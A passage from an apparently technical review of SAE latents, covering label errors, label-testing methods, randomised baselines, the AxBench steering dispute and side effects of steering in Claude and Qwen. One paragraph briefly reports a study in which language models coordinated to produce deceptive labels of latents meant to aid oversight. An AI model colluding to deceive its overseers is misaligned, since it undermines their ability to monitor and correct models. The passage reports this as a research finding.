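Another problem is that the encoder sets negative values to zero, so the list of active latents omits anything a vector subtracts. For example, much of the effect of a cheerfulness vector may come from subtracting sadness, but the sadness latent will not appear in the list.

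A user can avoid these errors by encoding the ordinary activations and subtracting afterwards. Since every activation is the sum of the decoder bias, the latents' contributions and the error, averaging over each group of texts and subtracting gives

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (\bar{z}_{i,+} - \bar{z}_{i,-})\,\mathbf{d}_i + (\bar{\mathbf{e}}_{+} - \bar{\mathbf{e}}_{-})$$

In the example, the cheerfulness latent now gets its correct value of 1, and a sadness latent can get a negative value. The last term measures how much of the steering vector the latents don't explain. The latents' labels can still be wrong.

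### Labels that have survived an experiment

Many labelling errors come from relying on a fixed set of excerpts, so one remedy is to write new texts and test whether the latent fires on them. Han and colleagues give a language model the ten excerpts that activate the latent most strongly and have it propose several competing descriptions. For each description, the model writes a text that should activate the latent if the description is right. A program measures the actual activation, and the model then accepts, rejects or refines the description, or tries another text. Finally, the accepted descriptions are combined into one label, which may list several unrelated triggers if the latent is polysemantic.

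The team tested this on three open models, at four layers each. For their main measure, generative accuracy, they had a language model write sentences from the finished label and measured the fraction that activated the latent to at least half the maximum in its ten strongest excerpts. Generative accuracy averaged 0.30 across the twelve layers for labels that GPT-5 wrote by Neuronpedia's method and 0.59 for labels from the new method, which also used GPT-5. The gain at individual layers ranged from 29% to 458%. The average simulation score rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71, and at one layer the score didn't rise.

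The results cover only ten latents per layer, so the figure for any one layer is rough. Han and colleagues report using about 26,500 tokens per turn of testing. At that rate, a single turn for every latent in one layer's SAE would take more than 400 million tokens if the SAE had 16,384 latents.

He and colleagues build the experiments into training instead. They train a language model to produce a label directly from a latent's decoder direction, which they insert into the model's own activations. The model first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then proposes several labels for each new latent, and another model writes texts to fit each one. A label's score is the latent's strongest activation on its texts. The researchers then train the labelling model to favour the highest-scoring label over a plausible but lower-scoring one.

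For example, the model first labeled one latent in Llama 3.1 8B "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the sentences written from this label activated the latent strongly enough to succeed. After two rounds of training, the label referred to the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, and to their cancellation and fate. All the sentences written from the new label activated the latent strongly enough.

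Averaged over the six layers tested, generative accuracy was 27% for Neuronpedia's default labels, written by the small model GPT-4o-mini. It was 41% for GPT-5's labels, 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 49% for the trained model's. Switching to GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 would therefore give most of the trained model's improvement over the default. On a measure of how well a label separates texts on which the latent fires from other texts, the trained model averaged 74% and GPT-5 71%.

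These experiments mostly test whether a label is enough to make the latent fire. They are a much weaker test of whether the label covers everything that makes it fire. The label "coffee" would get a perfect generative score for a latent that fires equally on coffee and tea, or for one that also fires on coffins. Training on this score could therefore favour labels that are too narrow. That would be a problem for someone who needs to know everything an ablation will affect, though not for someone who only wants to know how to trigger the latent.

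In the baseline results, a latent usually fails to respond at half strength to a text that a strong language model wrote to match its published label. That threshold is demanding, and some of the failed texts may have activated the latent weakly. Still, a user who chooses a latent by its label alone takes a considerable risk.

### What experts find that scores miss

DECODE, the tool for inspecting latents from Kim and colleagues described earlier, shows people the excerpts that activate a latent, labels from three models, and three scores for each label. It doesn't test new texts. The scores measure detection, fuzzing and how similar the label's meaning is to that of the excerpts. People then decide whether the label is adequate or, if it isn't, what went wrong. The label may have missed a pattern in the spelling or subject matter, or there may be no coherent pattern to describe.

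Three researchers each spent about two hours sorting an SAE's latents with DECODE, partly by hand and partly with a classifier. They rated 45–51% of the latents as well explained and another 43–46% as having no coherent pattern. If they are right, better labelling would not help with most of the failures, because those latents have no coherent pattern to describe.

The tool's developers compared these judgements with their own reference set of 233 latents. They also tested a rule that used only the scores and the similarity between latents. The rule correctly classified 84% of the well-explained latents, more than any of the researchers did. But it correctly classified only 10% of the incoherent ones, compared with 67–87% for the researchers, and classified 58% of them as well explained. High scores are therefore poor evidence that a latent has a coherent meaning, at least with the thresholds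 the developers chose.

The overall results were less impressive. Averaged across the five categories, the F1 score was 0.36 for the rule and 0.37 to 0.41 for the individual researchers. The judgements the researchers made by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while those the classifier extended to other latents scored below 0.30. Combining all three researchers gave 0.62, mainly because every latent in the reference set then had at least one judgement made by hand. Because the reference set reflects one developer's judgement, these scores measure how far people agree with him, not how often they are right. The percentages for the whole SAE also deserve caution because they rely largely on the classifier.

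Reading the label first can also mislead people. One of the three researchers read the descriptions before the excerpts. For a latent described as "missing", he looked for that word, found few examples and judged the label inadequate. He changed his mind when he noticed that the excerpts expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted". He reversed two other judgements for similar reasons. The two researchers who read the excerpts first did not have this problem. Another researcher wanted to be able to type in a text and see whether the latent fired, the kind of experiment that Han and colleagues automated.

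Kim and colleagues give another reason for keeping people involved. If language models both write and score the labels, errors they share will go unnoticed. Kim and colleagues also cite a study by Lermen and colleagues in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels. This matters if the labels are meant to help oversee language models.

### Scores for SAEs with random parts

A label that passes every test, including near misses and weak activations, describes when the latent fires, but the latent may still not be one of the model's own features. In the artificial data described earlier, most SAE designs missed nearly all the true features despite good reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues wanted to know whether the usual scores would reveal such a failure in a real model, where the true features are unknown.

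They trained SAEs in which they had fixed some parts at random values. If the scores measure whether an SAE has found the model's features, these handicapped SAEs should do much worse than normal ones. There were three kinds:

- A frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder and the biases.
- A soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions, and training may move each one only as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.
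- A frozen encoder has random encoder directions. Training can still set the threshold at which each latent fires and can choose the decoder directions freely.

In their main comparison, the handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 for label accuracy, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying texts with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The editing test changes the latents at a word such as "Paris" to the values they have at "Tokyo", then checks whether the model's answers place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. A trained mask selects which latents to change. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

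The headline figures do not all come from the same handicapped SAE. The table gives results for one design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Classifying with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Classifying with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
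| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No handicapped SAE matched the fully trained one on every measure. The one that came closest at classification did badly at editing, and the one that matched the fully trained SAE at editing was clearly worse at classification. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE three times and ran significance tests on these and similar comparisons. The fully trained SAE was significantly better at single-latent classification in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing in 20 of 30. With only three runs, the remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs were equally good.

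An edit that changed nothing would still score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would leave every other fact intact. At the other layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, all the SAEs, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. When none of the latents can edit much, the test can hardly distinguish good ones from random ones.

### What the handicapped SAEs still learn

The handicapped SAEs still learn a great deal, which is the strongest reason not to conclude from these results that SAEs are no better than random. With either kind of frozen decoder, training adjusts the whole encoder, and a label describes only what the encoder does. A latent in one of these SAEs can learn to fire on expressions of kindness, for example, and get an excellent label even though its decoder direction is nearly random.

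When the encoder was random, the labels got much worse. Only about 30% of those latents scored above 0.7, whereas the average was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. So label scores can show whether an encoder has learned anything. Some latents with a random encoder still score well because training sets a high threshold for each latent, so it fires only on the few tokens whose activations lie furthest along its direction. Similar tokens have similar activations, so these few often have something in common that a label can describe.

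A soft-frozen decoder isn't very random either. A direction of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction **r** has the form

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where **u** is perpendicular to **r** and has length 1. Training can choose **u** freely. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, a random **r** is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so training can give **d** a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In the absorption example, a latent with a similarity of only 0.12 was enough to determine whether the model could spell "short".

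Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the random starting directions. But this shows only that the soft-frozen SAE can't match the feature closely. Their other experiment is a better answer, because it required a similarity of 0.95 to the starting directions, which limits the similarity with a given feature to about 0.31. The editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the score for classification with one latent from 0.66 to 0.64. So the scores stay high even if the decoder directions can contain only a modest amount of any feature.

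For a user, the implication is that a good label says almost nothing about the decoder direction, through which steering acts.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train the handicapped versions and report the difference between them on each measure. A large difference would be evidence that training had found something.

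Their argument about TopK, the one design that did much better on the artificial data, is less convincing. They attribute its success there to its strict limit on the number of active latents, which leaves training fewer ways to find other solutions. On real activations, handicapped versions of TopK scored about as well as the fully trained one, so they infer that its advantage was an artefact of the simple data. But they had just argued that these scores can't show whether an SAE has found the true features, so the scores can't show that TopK failed to find them. TopK also did best on a more realistic artificial test with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs.

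### SAEs on untrained transformers

Another way to test the scores is to randomise the language model instead of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that SAEs produce features even from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing about language.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because an untrained transformer still represents each token by its own vector, and the random layers that follow mix these vectors without erasing them. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that fires whenever the text contains "coffee", and the label "the word coffee" would be correct and score well. The structure comes from words recurring in the text, not from anything the model has computed.

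A good label score is therefore not enough to show what a model has learned. Labels for single words are the least informative, because an SAE trained on an untrained model could have latents with the same labels. A latent that fires on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures is harder to explain without learning, because nothing in the spelling or the pixels connects these inputs. To test whether a latent reflects learning, researchers could train a second SAE on a randomised copy of the model and check whether labels of the same kind appear with similar scores.

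## What activates a latent and what changing it does

Even if a label perfectly describes what activates a latent, we can't infer from it what changing the latent will do. For a latent labeled X, three claims need separate evidence: that the latent detects X, which can be tested on texts with known content; that the model uses the latent when it handles X, which can be tested by ablation; and that raising the latent's activation produces X, which can be tested by amplification.

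### Opening and closing brackets

Suppose a model that writes code has a latent labeled "open brackets", which fires on every token inside an unclosed bracket and on no others. Later layers use the latent to decide when to close a bracket, so ablating it makes the model leave brackets open. Turning it up makes the model write closing brackets, although someone going by the label might expect more open ones.

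The model may also not use a latent at all. Suppose later layers respond only to the part of the activation that lies along a direction **u**. Moving the activation by *s* along the latent's decoder direction **d** changes that part by *s*(**d** · **u**), which is zero if the two directions are perpendicular. Changing the latent would then have no effect, even if the encoder detected its concept perfectly.

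Ablating a latent that reliably tracks an answer often only partly reduces the model's preference for that answer. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the beach, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In a small SAE trained on 2,000 such sentences, each of 16 names had at least one latent that fired strongly when that name was the right answer. Ten of these latents perfectly separated sentences with their name as the answer from sentences without the name. Ablating one of them lowered the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in raw scores, by only 0.67 on average, from about 3.8. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the latents still fired almost as strongly, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42.

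Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. The model still got 98% of sentences right after Munigety ablated fifteen name latents at once. Munigety attributes this to redundancy, but the latents stand for different names and each sentence has only one right answer, so most of the fifteen were irrelevant to any given sentence. Munigety also found that the most selective latents tended to have the smallest effects, with a correlation of −0.56. That correlation could be due to chance because it comes from only ten latents, and against this trend, the least selective latent had the third-smallest effect.

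### Input scores and output scores

Some real latents are like the bracket latent. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separately measures how closely a latent is tied to the tokens that activate it and to the tokens it makes the model write. Both scores start from the 20 tokens the model would favour most if the latent's decoder direction were its final activation. Reading off tokens this way is called the logit lens.

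For the input score, they collect 20 to 100 texts on which the latent fires and note the token in each that activates it most strongly. If *T* is the set of these tokens and ℓ is the list, the score is the share of *T* that appears in the list:

$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the latent turned up very high. They find the highest-ranked token from the list among the model's predictions for the next word, and combine its rank *r* and probability *p* into

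$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{steered} - P_{unsteered}$$

where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The rank matters little. In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a token ranked 1,000th still has a factor of 0.996, so the output score is practically the rise in the token's probability.

One latent at layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers use the latent to identify the word that has just occurred and predict what usually follows it. A latent at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its list consists of forms of "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

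Arad and her co-authors scored 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all. Input scores were high and output scores close to zero in the first half of the layers. The reverse was true in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few latents scored high on both, and those that did were often still poor for steering because they produced a word that goes with the concept instead of the concept itself. A latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses", and one for "mission" made it write "statement".

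The split comes partly from the method. Both scores depend on a list of words, so a latent for sarcasm or for the structure of an argument could score near zero on both and still affect what the model does. Low scores in the middle layers therefore don't show that the latents there do nothing.

Choosing latents by output score improved steering. Without selection, a 20-token continuation contained on average 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping random sets of the same size made no difference. Some of the gain came from avoiding early layers, since unselected latents from later layers already averaged about 0.8. The measure also favours the method, because it counts the same tokens on which the output score is based.

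### Labels written from effects

Labels based on the texts that activate a latent may not describe what changing it does, so for steering one could write labels from its effects instead. This mismatch was known before SAEs became popular. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron fired on all and only the texts its description covered, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts named.

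In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared the usual labels with two kinds based on a latent's effects. For the first, they apply the logit lens to the decoder direction, and a language model describes what the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens have in common. For the second, they turn the latent up on 32 random text fragments and show the language model the tokens whose scores changed most. Both methods take much less computation than searching a large text collection for examples.

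The team tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the label passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the team generated one set of texts with the latent turned up and one with each of two random latents turned up, adjusting the strengths so that all three changed the model's predictions by similar amounts. A judge model then had to pick the set that matched the label, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

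The usual labels generally did better on the input test and the effect-based ones on the output test, often by wide margins. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall, but they reached only about 66% on the output test for SAEs on the residual stream. If the judge guessed whenever it could not tell, it recognised the steered text for about half of the latents.

One latent in the paper activates on text about business and financial competition, but increasing its activation makes the model more likely to write the word "war". Together, these facts suggest that the latent helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A user who read only the usual label and suppressed the latent to reduce business content would mostly remove "war" as a metaphor for competition.

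The researchers took 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests and compared by hand the description of what activates each latent with the description of what changing it does. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the effect-based description was a broader version of the other. In another 23%, the two had to be combined to make sense of the latent, and in 13% they had no clear relation. Latents whose labels fail a test probably have descriptions that match less often, so 41% is likely an overestimate for latents in general.

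Effect-based labels can also describe latents that never fired on the text collection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to write inputs for 1,850 supposedly dead latents in Gemma-2-2B. The inputs activated 62% of those on the residual stream and 9% of those on the layers' internal outputs. Most of the successful inputs were just the start-of-text marker followed by one token, so these latents may never fire in ordinary use.

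Effect-based labels work only for effects that show up as particular words, and the team didn't distinguish words a latent promotes from words it suppresses. Effect-based labels also can't replace the usual labels for monitoring.

### The dispute over AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE steering with other ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. A judge model gives each answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero.

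The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, including the later runs by Arad and colleagues. Prompting means asking the model to include the concept. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights on examples, and ReFT-r1, which AxBench proposed, learns a steering direction from examples. The difference of means is the steering-vector method described earlier.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
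| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as reported in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and her co-authors report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores in *AxBench*, but compared with their own run without selection, the score rose by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, the *AxBench* score and their own score without selection differ by a factor of almost three, which they attribute to different instructions or an unstable judge. Small differences between methods on this benchmark are therefore unreliable.

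The comparison also favours the selected latents because their average covers fewer concepts. The benchmark pairs each concept with a latent, so discarding latents with low output scores discards their concepts too, while the other methods' averages cover every concept. Selection identifies the concepts an SAE can steer towards, but it doesn't help a user who needs one of the others.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They replaced the published labels with tags that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. They predicted that a post had a given tag if the share of its tokens on which a latent fired was above a threshold. They dropped rare tags and any latent with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 pairs of latent and tag whose predictions best matched the real tags.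 They also chose a steering strength for each pair, whereas *AxBench* had used a single setting for all latents.

With latents chosen in this way, steering at two layers of Gemma-2-9B matched the LoRA score from *AxBench* on several forums, but scored lower than prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on their own tags, where it might have scored higher. Prompting did score higher on the tags than on the published labels, which suggests that the tags were easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap between steering and prompting on the concept rating nearly closed, which easier concepts alone wouldn't explain. This is reasonable evidence that the latents do what their new labels describe, but not that steering with them matches LoRA.

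They also found that dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, and that latents that matched a tag well usually steered towards it. This partly conflicts with the claim that activations are a poor guide to effects. It may be because a latent for a topic fires throughout a text about that topic, including while the model is writing it. Detecting the topic and continuing it are then nearly the same task, which is not the case for a latent that marks a single word such as "primary".

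Jørgensen and Hansen nonetheless concede much of the original criticism in their rebuttal. SAE steering was attractive mainly because it needed no labelled data, but they used labelled data both to choose the latents and to name them. They present their results as evidence that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but their baseline of 100 random latents with published labels performed much worse. Someone with thousands of tagged posts could also use them to train one of the other methods. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what a latent represents than for running a product.

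### Whether interpretable SAEs steer better

An SAE whose latents are easier to label might be better for steering, even if individual labels are unreliable. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an average detection score for its labels and an average steering score from the *AxBench* procedure.

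Kendall's τ between the rankings of SAEs by label quality and by steering performance was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. τ is roughly the share of pairs of SAEs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the SAE with better labels was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs. The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of 320 or more, τ was not distinguishable from zero.

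Wang and colleagues then restricted each SAE to latents with a strong effect on the model's predictions. Their preferred measure of this effect is the change in −ln *p* when they turn up a latent, where *p* is the probability of the most likely next token. If *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.8, −ln *p* falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of −1.39. Unlike the output score, this measure doesn't depend on which token becomes more likely. They ranked latents by the size of this change, tried several groups and kept the group that steered best.

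| Average steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new measure improved the averages by between 13% and 41% over the output score, but it did worse in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and design. The 52.52% average improvement that the paper reports is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection.

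After selection, τ fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't predict steering among the latents that matter most for control. The evidence is less decisive, because scores based on fewer latents are noisier and choosing the best of several groups adds more noise, both of which would weaken any correlation. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether a well-labelled latent steers better than a poorly labelled one in the same SAE. The result is still good evidence against choosing an SAE for steering by its label scores alone.

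Another common approach is to select many latents at once, ranking them by how much their activity differs between texts that do and don't show a desired behaviour. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that adding more of the top-ranked latents stopped helping after a point and sometimes hurt. They attribute part of the problem to splitting, since a latent for a fragment of a concept can fire less strongly, and so rank low, even if its decoder direction is useful. Including latents similar to the top-ranked ones improved results consistently but modestly. On Llama-2-7B, for example, one method's success rate at steering sentiment rose from 59.7% to 62.7%.

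### One latent with different effects in different contexts

The methods so far look for latents that push the output in one direction, but some latents may have a consistent function without doing so. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes value-like latents, which are tied to fixed information such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like latents, which are tied to an operation on whatever the context contains. A latent that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the text would be pointer-like.

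They looked for pointer-like latents in Gemma-2-2B using four kinds of prompt. The first repeats a sequence of random words, and during the repeat the model has to give the word that came next the first time. The second pairs arbitrary sets of trigger words with arbitrary labels, and the model has to give the right label. The third uses rules about invented categories, and the fourth asks for translations. They kept latents that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, whatever the answer, and ablated them together. As a control, they ablated 20 other sets of latents, each the same size and about as active. These are the results for the TopK SAE on examples that the unaltered model always got right.

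| Task | Latents ablated | Accuracy after ablation | Accuracy with control sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Trigger words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Invented categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

This is strong evidence that the model uses these latents. The effects were much smaller in the ReLU SAE, where copying accuracy fell only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls.

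To see whether a latent always affects the output in the same way, the researchers ablated it in *n* different contexts. In each they recorded the change **Δ** in the model's raw scores for every token in its vocabulary. They then averaged the cosine similarity between all pairs of changes:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k}\cos(\mathbf{\Delta}_i, \mathbf{\Delta}_k)$$

If removing a latent for France always lowers the score for "France" and changes nothing else, every **Δ** points the same way and *C* is 1. A copying latent can have a *C* of 0 even though it does the same job in every context. Removing it lowers the score of whichever word the model should copy, and if that word is different each time, the changes are perpendicular. Nobody could use this latent to steer the model towards a particular word, and a list of the tokens it promotes would look meaningless.

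Across three SAE designs, few latents had one consistent direction of effect when ablated. Pointer-like latents mostly had diffuse effects. The effects of value-like latents more often followed a pattern, but describing it usually took several directions. Ablating a given latent always moves the activation along the same line, so this variety arises in the later layers.

The way the team chose the latents explains some of this contrast. Requiring a latent to be active regardless of the answer practically rules out latents that promote one answer. The value-like group is also very broad, with 12,900 latents in the ReLU SAE, or about a fifth of the total, and probably not all of them are about countries. The measure also gives tiny effects the same weight as large ones and counts changes in the scores of tokens that the model would never have written, so someone steering towards a topic might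 not notice much of this variation. Still, the experiment shows how a latent can have a correct label and a large effect on the model but be useless for producing what the label names.

### Known and unknown entities

A latent that indicates whether the model recognises a name would help reduce hallucination, since the model could answer when it recognises the person or place and decline to answer when it doesn't. Ferrando and colleagues found such latents in Gemma-2-2B in 2024. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), a workshop paper, Caio Vicentino looked for them in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained for reasoning, and tested whether they could control when it declines.

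The best single latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, meaning it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of one known and one unknown entity 81% of the time. An ordinary probe scored 0.887, and the confidence intervals overlapped, so the latent was a reasonable detector but no more accurate than the probe. Steering with the latent did not change how well the model's refusals matched which entities were known or unknown to it.

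Vicentino then ablated the 200 top-ranked latents together, about 0.3% of the SAE. The effect was four to eight standard deviations from the average for random sets of 200. That would normally count as a clear success, but the model was answering more often by making things up. When Claude checked the answers about known entities, the share of wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to 0%.

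The model's low accuracy before the intervention makes it hard to predict what the same ablation would do to a model that usually answers correctly. The random control ruled out the possibility that removing any 200 latents would have the same effect, but it couldn't show whether the effect was the desired one. An evaluation that counted only refusals couldn't have shown this either.

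## Strength, context and side effects of steering

A latent that has the expected effect in one test may have a different one at another strength, on another prompt, or when other latents change at the same time. The sixth premise is that the effect holds under all the conditions where people use the latent. Demonstrations that steer with one latent at one or two strengths can't test this.

### Twenty-nine latents in Claude

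Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure side effects systematically. The team chose 29 latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics, and steered with each at strengths from −20 to 20. They checked general ability with two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (many subjects) and PubMedQA (biomedical questions). Accuracy stayed fairly level for all 29 latents at strengths between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range.

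Within the range, steering some latents also changed things their labels didn't mention. Raising a latent labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A latent for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 points. A latent for immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 4 points.

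Not all of these side effects come from the SAE. In *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) also told Claude in the prompt to hold various views on abortion, instead of steering it. Its share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%, depending on the view. The model seems to associate the two issues, so even a direction that represented only opposition to abortion might change answers about immigration. A user who wants to change only one of them has this problem with prompting as well as steering.

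The stable accuracy alone does not show that steering can change answers without side effects, because a latent that does nothing also leaves accuracy unchanged. The immigration latent barely changed the answers it should have affected most, so we would expect MMLU accuracy to stay the same. The abortion latent is a better example because it had a large effect within the same range.

Multiple-choice tests also miss damage to ordinary writing. In an example in the appendix, the model was asked to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and". With the gender bias latent at 5, inside the supposedly safe range, the model completed the sentence but added a comment on the history of nursing. At 12, it wrote about men in elementary teaching and never completed the sentence.

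Anthropic also found two latents, for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, that reduced bias scores in all nine categories tested, though the neutrality latent slightly lowered accuracy on the bias test. The team drew only ten answers per question and steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered. A safe range found for one model may not exist for another. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) reports that steering Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini towards refusing unsafe requests lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning, although the model refused none of the benchmark questions.

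### A self-disclaimer that turns into contemplation

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) propose a table called a steering grid, with a column for each steering strength and a row for each kind of intervention: one latent, several latents together, or a random direction of matched size. The usual test of a label covers one cell of this table, meaning one kind of intervention at one strength.

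The researchers asked small instruction-tuned models questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?" The models tended to answer in a narrow vocabulary. Qwen3-1.7B wrote about consciousness and reality, for example, and Gemma-2-2B about being an AI. The researchers picked latents that were more active on these answers than on recipes and repair instructions, and labelled each from the answers that activated it most. To steer, they scaled a latent's decoder direction to length 1, multiplied it by the chosen strength and added the result at every token.

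Qwen's latent 26221 has the label "AI self-disclaimer". The table shows the results of steering it at five strengths, with 96 answers at each strength to questions such as "Are you sentient?" Lexical diversity is the number of distinct words divided by total words, shown relative to the unsteered answers.

| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
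| Relative lexical diversity | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Answers flagged as broken | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Turning the latent up removed the disclaimers, which should not have happened if the latent simply produced them. At +500, the model instead described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Most of these answers soon began repeating phrases, and only 12 of the 96 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering.

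A similar latent in Gemma, number 3997, gave a cleaner example. When the researchers turned it down to −200, every answer used "we", compared with 6% before, and the text was as varied as normal. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%. A reader could predict that drop from the label, but not the use of "we". The researchers describe the new voice as replacing the disclaimer, although most answers had both.

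For Qwen, the contemplative voice might have been much less surprising with a better label. When the researchers gave two copies of Claude the ordinary answers that activated latent 26221 most strongly, both described introspective reflection without mentioning disclaimers. The original labels were also based only on the study's own set of answers. A broad text collection might have shown more of what activates the latent.

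A fall in the labelled behaviour at high strength doesn't by itself show that a latent has a second effect. When Qwen's latent for metaphysical questions was steered, the share of outputs containing philosophical words fell from 49% at strength 0 to 1% at +1,000, but 89% of the outputs at +1,000 were broken. A latent for humans creating art behaved much as expected, with the share of outputs showing the labelled behaviour rising from 0% at −1,000 to 99% at +500.

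Nobody knows how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen latents with a rule fixed in advance. The rule flagged one, whose outputs were endless repetition. They point out that Qwen's text deteriorates at the strengths needed to change its voice, so the screen had little chance of finding coherent switches.

### Suppressing three latents together

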